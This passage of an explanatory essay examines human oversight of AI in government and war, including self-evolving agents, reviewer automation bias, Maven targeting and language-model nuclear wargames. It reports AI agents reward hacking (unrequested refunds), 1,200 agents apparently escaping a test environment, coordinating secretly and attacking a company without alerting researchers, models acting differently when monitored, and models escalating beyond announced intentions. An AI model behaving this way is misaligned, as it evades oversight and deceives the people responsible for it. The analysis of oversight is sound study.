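Open-ended evolution would keep producing new kinds of systems without a fixed target. The Darwin Gödel Machine is some way from that. It was what the biologists call a breeder scenario, because people chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents ran in an isolated environment where they couldn't obtain more computers.

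Researchers also use "self-evolving" for a single agent that changes as it works, with no population of agents to select from. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) compared the safety of such agents before and after they changed their own model, memory, tools or workflow. In one test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had built up a memory of earlier tasks. Nobody had tried to make it less safe, and its weights hadn't changed.

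The same study describes a customer-service agent that offered refunds customers hadn't asked for after its memory linked refunds with high ratings. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) classes such cases as reward hacking during use, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. This is similar to pleasing officials, but the refund agent changed its own behaviour, so the change belongs in the second term of the Price equation. A government that replaced its agents only after careful audits could still have this problem between audits.

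Work in 2026 has moved towards longer runs and richer environments. The main example in Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) is Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its instructions, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. It can also update the underlying model without restarting. This allows a lot of variation and inheritance, but in a single agent rather than a population. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) evolved prompts, the written instructions given to a model, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an artificial market.

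Rana and Singh propose five properties for judging whether a system in use could evolve:

- It can create new copies or instances by itself.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has some way of producing variants, such as rewriting itself.
- Something favours certain variants, whether test scores, market success or avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computers or an institution's procedures.

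The Darwin Gödel Machine had the middle three, but a program written by people started each new agent, and the agents had tightly restricted access to the outside world. The agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve* could keep and vary their memories, but they did not compete to be copied.

These experiments all took place in research settings, not in public institutions. The closest government counterpart described so far is FedAI, the United Arab Emirates' shared platform. Exchanging agents allows inheritance, and local adjustments would introduce variation. If federal bodies mostly adopt the agents their colleagues like, selection will occur too, though people would still decide what to copy. The announcements don't show that any trait has spread this way.

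Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record which instructions, memories and tools each version inherited. Together with audits of what the agents report, these records would have let the invented government see the problem after two rounds, when the pleasing agents had reached 59%.

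## What human oversight requires and when it fails

In the hypothetical government with 1,000 agents, good records would have revealed the flattery after two rounds. But someone would still have had to read them, notice the pattern and have the power to drop the agents responsible. Rules about AI often require only that a person be included somewhere in the procedure.

### Where the person stands

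A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a day. The agency could put a human in the loop, meaning an official must approve each decision before it takes effect. It could put a human on the loop, meaning the system decides by itself while an official watches and intervenes if something looks wrong. Or it could keep a human in command, meaning people set the system's aims and limits and decide whether to use it at all.

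Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, would match oversight to risk, with a human on the loop for low-risk work, in the loop where a mistake could do serious harm, and in command in areas such as public policy and defence. They also warn that human approval causes delay and that the person who gives it can become a scapegoat for failures in an opaque system.

An agency can use all three at once, and the one that involves people most often may not give them the most control. An official who approves a claim every minute may change almost nothing, while a director who forbids the system to refuse disability claims changes thousands of decisions with one instruction.

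### Five conditions

An opinion article, FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, points out that a reviewer can satisfy the formal requirement and still lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. If support is split into the authority to object and a motive to do so, there are five conditions:

- The official needs information that does not come only from the system. If its summary of a claim leaves out a doctor's letter, she has no way of knowing that the letter exists.
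- She needs enough competence to recognise a wrong answer, which usually means that she could have decided the claim herself.
- She needs time to read the file before the decision takes effect.
- She needs authority to change the decision and, if the same mistake keeps coming back, to have the system suspended.
- She needs a motive to object. If her manager counts finished claims and asks her to justify every disagreement, agreeing is the easier way to keep her job.

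Oversight requires all five conditions, so small gaps in each add up. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. In practice they tend to fail together, because an official in a hurry reads less and argues less.

### Observing, comparing and correcting

Engineers and management theorists have long described control as a loop of measuring what is happening, comparing it with what should happen, and acting on the difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) builds on this tradition. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and describes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.

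Any of the steps can fail while the others work. One of their examples is a bus company that reviews its routes using data from its timetable app. Elderly passengers rarely appear in such data, so the company may cut the routes they depend on, however carefully it analyses the figures. Comparison fails if the benefits agency tracks how many claims its system refuses but nobody has worked out how many it should refuse. Correction fails if the agency finds the mistake only after a family has lost its home.

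A working loop may also be too weak for its surroundings. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety: a controller must have enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it faces. In a simple version, D disturbances can occur and the controller has R responses. If any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below

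D / R

Suppose the benefits system can go wrong in 12 ways, and the reviewer can approve a claim, refuse it or send it back. With only those three responses, at least four different outcomes will occur, although the agency wants only the correct payment. To get the correct payment every time, the reviewer would need 12 responses, one for each fault.

People may not need to become as complex as a system to oversee it, although the formula seems to imply that they do. Switching the system off breaks the formula's condition, because every fault then leads to the same outcome: the system stops deciding claims. This one response can deal even with faults that nobody foresaw, provided that the agency can cope with the result. It can if experienced caseworkers are able to take over. Keeping those caseworkers is therefore part of oversight, because 10,000 claimants a day will wait if they have left.

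Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it does in practice. An agency may have the legal right to suspend its AI system but never use it, because every suspension would make the agency miss a target for processing claims. Oversight must also be fast enough to keep up with changes in the AI system. A thermostat that takes a reading once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the boiler, and an annual audit has the same weakness when the supplier changes the model every six months.

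The framework doesn't specify how much variety an agency needs, and nobody has a unit for measuring it. The framework helps identify which control has been lost and who has lost it. A delivery company doesn't steer its drivers' trucks, but it can still get parcels delivered on time. Similarly, a government can let software decide individual claims and still control its benefits policy, if it can tell whether the policy is working and change it.

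### What 20 reviewers can check

Suppose the agency employs 20 reviewers who work eight hours a day and need ten minutes to check a claim properly. Each can check 48 claims a day, so together they can check 960 of the 10,000, or 9.6%. If the number of claims grows tenfold and the staff stays the same, they can check 0.96%.

An agency that must have a person approve every claim can still comply by giving each claim less time. Its reviewers have 9,600 minutes a day between them, which allows 58 seconds per claim at 10,000 claims a day and less than six seconds at 100,000. To check every claim properly, the agency would need 209 reviewers at the lower volume and 2,084 at the higher one.

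The agency would learn more from a random sample. If 2% of decisions are wrong, 960 random claims will include about 19 wrong ones, which is enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. A sample of that size works just as well for 100,000 claims. But even if the reviewers recognise every mistake in the sample, they correct only those 19. Another 181 people get a wrong decision that day, or 1,981 when there are 100,000 claims. Sampling can help the agency decide whether to keep using the system, but it does little for the people whose claims are not reviewed.

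The agency could have its reviewers concentrate on doubtful claims, but if the AI system selects those claims, it will leave out the ones it gets wrong with high confidence.

### How people respond to wrong advice

All of this assumes that a reviewer who has ten minutes uses them well. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong, could make those minutes useless. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

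Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from what was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. The researchers think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a short introductory course could make officials rely on it more.

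These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they are a better measure of how much AI advice persuades people than of how often it misleads them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied misleading advice directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the others.

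The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot show this because cadets differ from other young people in many ways. They were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the others identified 52%, which is close to guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group, so skill may not explain the difference.

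The experiment is less informative about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all the trials they examined. Only about half of those trials contained correct advice, so this would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the figure includes many people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the advice. Rejecting correct advice can be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to the same paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

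Experiments closer to civilian government have found less deference to algorithms. In one, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. A second experiment added the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Reviewers who seem alert on average may therefore accept errors that match their prejudices.

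These experiments are short, while an official may work with the same system for years. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on this question. Over time, people came to rely more on systems that simply gave them the answer than on systems that helped them think the problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. The article gives no sample or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

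According to a Stanford University analysis cited by Spatola, explaining the system's answer, a popular remedy, reduces over-reliance only when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the answer. An official with 58 seconds per claim is unlikely to read a two-page justification.

None of these experiments tests an official who only monitors the system. Such an official's typical mistake would be to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. The aircraft task could not measure such mistakes, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their first answer.

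### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do damage, even if reviewers catch a few mistakes. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In his reading of the evidence, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. The policies nevertheless treat human review as what makes an algorithm permissible, so governments adopt faulty or controversial systems with a false sense of security.

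If journalists find that a benefits agency's AI system wrongly refuses disabled claimants, the agency can reply that an official approved every refusal. This shifts the blame from the people who bought the system to an official who had less than a minute to review each file.

Green wants governments to keep human reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. Green would forbid any system that violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, regardless of who reviews its output.

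The evidence from the cadets and the experiments with teachers suggests that his first point doesn't hold for some people and some tasks. His second point holds even if reviewers are useful, as long as they catch less than policymakers assume, and few agencies measure how much reviewers catch. His remedy has a similar weakness, because the people who approve a system may not understand it, and six months later the supplier may replace the version they approved.

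### What a low rate of overruling shows

Agencies often know how many of a system's decisions their officials overrule. A low number may mean the system is accurate, or that nobody is paying attention. Here are two hypothetical agencies whose officials each overrule 90 out of 10,000 decisions and never overrule a correct one.

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system | 100 | 900 |
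| Share of them that officials catch | 90% | 10% |
| Decisions that officials overrule | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 10 | 810 |

Officials overrule 0.9% of decisions in both agencies, but the second agency harms 81 times as many people. A high rate would be just as hard to interpret, since officials might be overruling correct decisions.

An agency can tell the two situations apart by slipping 100 claims with known mistakes into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. The first agency's reviewers would catch about 90 and the second's about 10. The agency can then estimate how many mistakes the system makes by dividing the 90 real overrulings by the share of planted mistakes caught, which gives 100 in the first case and 900 in the second. Airport security services use the same method when their software inserts a picture of a gun into the X-ray image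 of an ordinary suitcase.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers can therefore become worse at catching mistakes as a system improves, because they go for weeks without seeing one.

This method works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, and someone has to remove them before a claimant gets a wrong letter. The agency should also include unusual claims that the system decided correctly, or reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything strange. The agency can only plant mistakes it knows how to recognise. It can easily make up a wrongly calculated rent allowance, but for a pension reform, experts would disagree about which answer was wrong.

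### Parliaments, courts, auditors, the press and voters

An official who reviews a claim can correct that claim, but a country needs other overseers to change the rule that causes wrong refusals or to withdraw the system. Her corrections may even hide a fault in the system if she fixes 50 wrong refusals a day and nobody asks why there are so many.

A parliament can question the minister, change the law and refuse funding, but this may take months. Courts can strike down a decision and demand reasons for it, but they see only the cases that someone brings, and people who don't suspect a mistake won't sue. Auditors can examine thousands of files and compare one year with the next, though in many countries they can only recommend changes. Journalists can't compel anyone to act, but they may hear from families whom the official statistics missed. Voters can remove the whole government, but only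 every few years, and they have to judge its AI systems together with its taxes, schools and wars.

These overseers don't need to understand the model. A judge can use the law and the claimant's papers to decide whether the claimant was entitled to the money. Because each overseer learns about problems in a different way, together they can notice more kinds of fault than a larger number of identical reviewers could. If three bodies each miss half of all serious faults, and do so independently, only one in eight of those faults will go unnoticed.

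These overseers lose their independence if they all rely on summaries from the same AI model. They also depend on the agency's records, so an agency that doesn't log which version of the system decided a claim weakens all of them. They are also slow, so their criticism may come too late, a problem Wiener described.

### Using AI to oversee AI

In July 2026 even OpenAI, a leading AI developer, did not notice at first when its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The National Law Review, which names neither company, reports that the environment held more than 1,200 agents. It says they coordinated on a makeshift message board and were trying to pass a test they expected to fail. No agent alerted a researcher, and the developer found out only after one of the targets had begun to track the attack.

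OpenAI had the authority to stop its own agents and far more expertise than a benefits agency would have, but its oversight failed at observation, the first step of the loop. People can't read the messages of 1,200 agents in real time, so any developer or agency running that many agents will need software to do much of the monitoring.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people, or weaker AI systems they trust, supervise stronger AI systems. Such oversight is plausible because checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, an AI assistant that could not write a complicated tax program may still find the line that counts pensions twice. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure how far this advantage goes by having AI models of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other.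 They estimated how the overseer's chances fall as the gap in strength widens. They measured that gap in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%.

They then calculated what would happen if trusted models checked a slightly stronger model, which would then join them in checking the next. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10% when the overseer had to find a deliberately hidden flaw in a program, and 9.4% in a war game. The chances were lower for larger gaps. These estimates come from games and do not measure the risk in any ministry, where an overseer might have several attempts and better tools. They suggest that success depends greatly on what the overseer has to check, and that a chain of AI overseers does not guarantee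 it.

Overseeing a stronger system is easier when the overseer can read how it reached its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they respond, and a person or a second model can search that text for signs of cheating. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at several leading developers, called this a "new and fragile opportunity". It is fragile because the text may not match the computation that produced the answer. Training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning may teach it to leave out the revealing parts, and future models may reason in numbers that nobody can read.

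Developers acknowledged related problems in 2026. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's safety policy treats losing the ability to understand and oversee a model as a way of losing control. The policy lists capabilities that could lead to this, including a model's awareness that it is being monitored and its ability to behave differently when it is. The National Law Review reports another developer's warning that if AI systems build their successors, misaligned behaviour could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

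The benefits agency could test an AI monitor the same way as its human reviewers, by planting errors, and could repeat the test whenever a supplier changes either model. It could also buy the monitor from a different supplier, so the two systems are less likely to make the same mistakes. But someone at the agency still has to know what a wrong decision looks like to plant one.

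## AI in war and nuclear crises

Human oversight of AI is harder in war than in a benefits agency, which can plant errors to test its reviewers and repay a family it has wronged. A military command cannot undo a missile strike. It may also have only minutes to decide how to respond to an attack, since a missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour. Secrecy usually keeps courts, journalists and voters from learning of a strike until after it has happened. Commanders who insist on careful review also have to worry that the enemy has abandoned it.

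### From sensor to strike

The United States used AI on a large scale to choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, software that the company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, makes it possible to follow a strike through the system:

1. The software collects data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East (Central Command) fed it from 179 sources.
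2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each potential target.
3. Analysts check the labels.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A user picks one and orders the strike. Under US doctrine, the decision to hit a target belongs to a commander.
6. The same sensors show the result.

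People decide at the third and fifth steps. Language models can now also answer analysts' questions, find patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Much of the reduction in staff came from automating tedious work. Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, said that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together. But a smaller team has fewer people who might notice that something looks wrong.

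Older accuracy figures suggest how much the analysts' check matters. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In 2021, an experimental Air Force system was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. An officer who checked only its low-confidence detections would have missed most of its mistakes. CSIS reports that Maven has since improved, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how it performed in Iran.

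### What "5,000 targets a day" counts

According to a widely repeated claim, Maven raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to more than 5,000. Asia Times attributes the claim to remarks made to Wired magazine by an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government.

The figure of 5,000 a day can't be a count of strikes. The Pentagon's chief AI officer put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a similar total from the White House. That is about 340 targets a day, while 5,000 a day would have added up to 190,000.

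The claim more likely describes how fast the system can process targets. CSIS cites an anonymous official at the same agency who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Together, those gains would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000. This matches the claimed figure but doesn't prove that anyone calculated it this way.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the air campaign, but that number is a poor measure of AI's contribution. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains that the forces were working from a target list Central Command had kept for a long time.

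Capacity still matters for oversight because the same number of reviewers have less time for each target when the daily total rises, as with the benefits agency's claims. In Iran, though, thousands of people had helped build the target lists in advance.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Most reports put the death toll above 150, and most of the dead were children. The US target database still classified the building as part of a naval facility. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation. People later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. It is unclear whether anyone carried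 out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign believe people made the mistake and AI might have caught it. An internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021, before the military used AI for targeting on this scale.

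In September, however, Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven to select targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* repeats this report and includes Palantir's reply that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. These accounts can both be true, because people can enter a mistake in a database and a fast system can then pass it to a commander who assumes that somebody has checked it.

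A test that the evaluation company Vals published in November 2026 gives some reason to doubt that AI would have caught the error. Vals showed AI models public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the military compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, more often than any of the other 13 models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. OpenAI's models never marked the school when asked plainly, but they marked it in 28%, 34% and 41% of trials when the researchers presented the task as a game.

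According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, Anthropic replied that the test measured image recognition, not competence in a real military operation, and that such uses break its rules. The company also said that today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Opus 5.5 came out about seven months after the strike, so it played no part in the attack. The test is also a poor guide to what AI could do with other evidence, such as the Iranian business listings in which Reuters found the school.

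### Wargames played by language models

Marking a target is a narrower task than advising a leader whether to fight. Researchers study the broader task by having language models play wargames.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack), for 150 simulations in total. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

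All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over a whole simulation. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of its actions in that scenario and about 7% of those by GPT-4-Base, a model without the later training that makes models safer and more obedient. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks.

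These models are now obsolete, but they show how much a model's tendency to escalate can change between versions. GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models and its successor, GPT-4, was among the least, so a government that had tested one would have learned little about the other. A future model could instead be more escalatory than the one it replaces.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis between two fictional powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further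 gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more severe than intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated lesser nuclear actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing.

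GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it mostly showed restraint and lost all four games against the other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of its eight games against the other models. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. An official who had seen only the games without deadlines would still have badly misjudged the model.

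### From a game to real advice

The rules of Payne's game help explain why his models escalated. A player gained ground by escalating further than its opponent, and although nuclear combat also wore down both sides' forces, no player had a population to answer to. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing well. The rules less easily explain why the models never made even a symbolic concession, since a losing player might have wanted to limit the damage.

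People did not play the same game in Payne's study, so it can't show whether they would have done better than the models. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models were also highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Rivera and colleagues add that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were. The older models did worse than people in these comparisons, but the comparisons don't show how an expert would act after reading a newer model's advice.

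*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes between chatbots that advise people, systems that suggest courses of action but can't carry them out, and agents with authority to act. The models in both wargames had that authority. According to CSIS, Maven needs a person to order the strike. A reckless suggestion does no harm if an officer rejects it, but automation bias and time pressure make rejection less likely.

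Simulations are probably most useful for finding advice that changes when it shouldn't. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a model the same nine rounds of a fictional crisis and asks it to decide the tenth, changing only the language. Any consistent difference in its choices must come from the language. A defence ministry could test its own AI adviser this way with translated, reworded or reordered reports, and repeat the test for each new version of the adviser. It wouldn't need to know the right decision, because it would only be checking whether answers to the same question conflict.

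*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related benchmark of 400 geopolitical scenarios, in which answers varied substantially with the model and the country it represented. Some of that variation may be sensible, because countries have different interests, but a government would need to find out how much of it is unjustified before relying on such a system.

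### When both sides automate

The main fear about automated crises is that two systems could respond to each other faster than leaders can intervene. If each response takes two minutes and the leaders need 30 minutes to reach each other by phone, the systems will have made 15 responses before the leaders talk. If a person had to approve each response, and each then took 15 minutes, the systems would have made only two.

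More moves also mean more chances for an accident. If one move in 20 goes wrong, the low end of the range in Payne's game, the chance of at least one accident before the call is 54% with 15 moves and about 10% with two. The rate is assumed for the game, not measured in any real system, but making more moves in the same time raises the risk whatever the exact rate.

Messages between opponents may do little to slow escalation. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 60–70% of its more severe actions. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

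The opposing argument is that AI could calm a crisis by giving leaders better information and more time. If a president has 30 minutes to respond to a missile warning, cutting the analysis from 15 minutes to two gives her 28 minutes to think instead of 15. Software also doesn't get tired or panic. But Payne notes that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so a lack of fear may not be an advantage.

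A false alarm in 1983 supports part of each argument. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles reported. Better sensors might have prevented the alarm, but it went no further because a person had time to doubt the warning.

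Patience works best if the other side is patient too. In Payne's tournament, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and demonstrations, while two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 finished in seven turns. A government can't choose its rival's software, but it can use automation to speed up analysis while still requiring people to approve any response. That keeps most of the benefit of better information, though leaders may abandon the requirement if they expect their rival to strike first.

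### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. Their statement was a political commitment that did not define human control, and no treaty or inspections backed it.

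It also covered only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still interpret the radar, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the president's options. A president with six minutes and no other source of information would keep formal authority, but the system may hold much of the real authority. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment that also covered actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use. That wording addresses the problem more directly, but it doesn't specify how much a person must do. Rivera and colleagues mention a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 that would have required human oversight in nuclear decisions.

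Later US–China talks would strengthen the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons if they extended it to warning and advice, or gave each side a way to verify the other's compliance. President Donald Trump's public position makes new limits look unlikely. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that he said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. As quoted there, the remark is about AI in general and doesn't withdraw the pledge.

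None of the published accounts of Maven or the wargame experiments described above shows a self-improving AI system in nuclear command. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The lack of public evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a tax office, because nuclear command is more secret. Self-improving AI could also affect nuclear decisions without having launch authority. If a supplier's AI helped build a new version of the software that interprets missile warnings, the president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 pledge requires, but she would rely on warnings from a system that her staff might not yet know when to doubt.

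## The argument that self-improving AI in government would escape oversight

A president who relies on a warning system that her staff can't judge has lost some oversight, although nobody broke a rule and she still gives the orders. The argument that this could happen across government, and get worse as AI improves itself, has four premises:

1. Governments will delegate more decisions to AI as AI systems improve.
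2. The systems will change faster than governments review the mandates they gave them.
3. The people who oversee the systems will come to depend on them.
4. States will need their citizens less, so the pressures that kept governments responsive will weaken.

Under the first premise, more decisions depend on AI. The second and third concern whether officials can still find its mistakes, and the fourth concerns whether anyone outside government can make them look for those mistakes. If the fourth is false, a government might lose oversight only temporarily, because angry voters could force it to rebuild its checks.

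### Will governments keep delegating?

Budget cuts, foreign rivals and targets like the UAE's already push officials to delegate to AI systems. If those systems also keep improving, the first premise can seem too obvious to need defending.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to doubt this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people controlled. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Each has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so methods can improve quickly while a ministry hardly changes.

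Their evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complicated models are hard to test. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One reason was that the model had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

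Adoption is also slow where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work around it. A ministry that gives every official a chatbot may likewise see little change until it redesigns its procedures.

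Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI learns slowly where experience is difficult or dangerous to gain. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn from crashes. Economic policy is harder still, since no country should let an AI system try out hundreds of tax reforms on its population.

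Some of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Caputo's count of AI uses across the US government shows that agencies have since adopted a good deal, though it doesn't measure how much work AI does in each use. The war with Iran is a harder case for the claim that governments are slow to adopt AI for consequential tasks, since choosing targets is about as consequential as a task can be. Still, nine years passed between the start of Project Maven in 2017 and the war. Some delegation also avoids the procurement processes and safety tests that usually slow adoption, as when Sweden's prime minister asked a chatbot for a second opinion.

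The objection therefore weakens forecasts of when governments will delegate more than it weakens the premise that they will. Factories did eventually electrify. But a slow transition would give courts, auditors and parliaments decades to learn from mistakes, which would make the rest of the argument much weaker.

A few impressive or disappointing AI models won't settle the disagreement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the essay, calls it strange that interest in the thesis surged after the release of GPT-5, a model that disappointed many people. For government, better evidence would be the share of important decisions that officials hand over to AI and how long each agency takes to do so.

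### Twenty-four versions under one mandate

Suppose a finance ministry reviews the mandate of its budget system every four years. The supplier used to send a new version every six months but now sends one every two months, so 24 new versions act under one mandate before the ministry reviews it again.

Suppose also that each version keeps the aims the ministry intended with probability *p*, whatever happened with the others. The probability that all 24 do so is

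*p*²⁴

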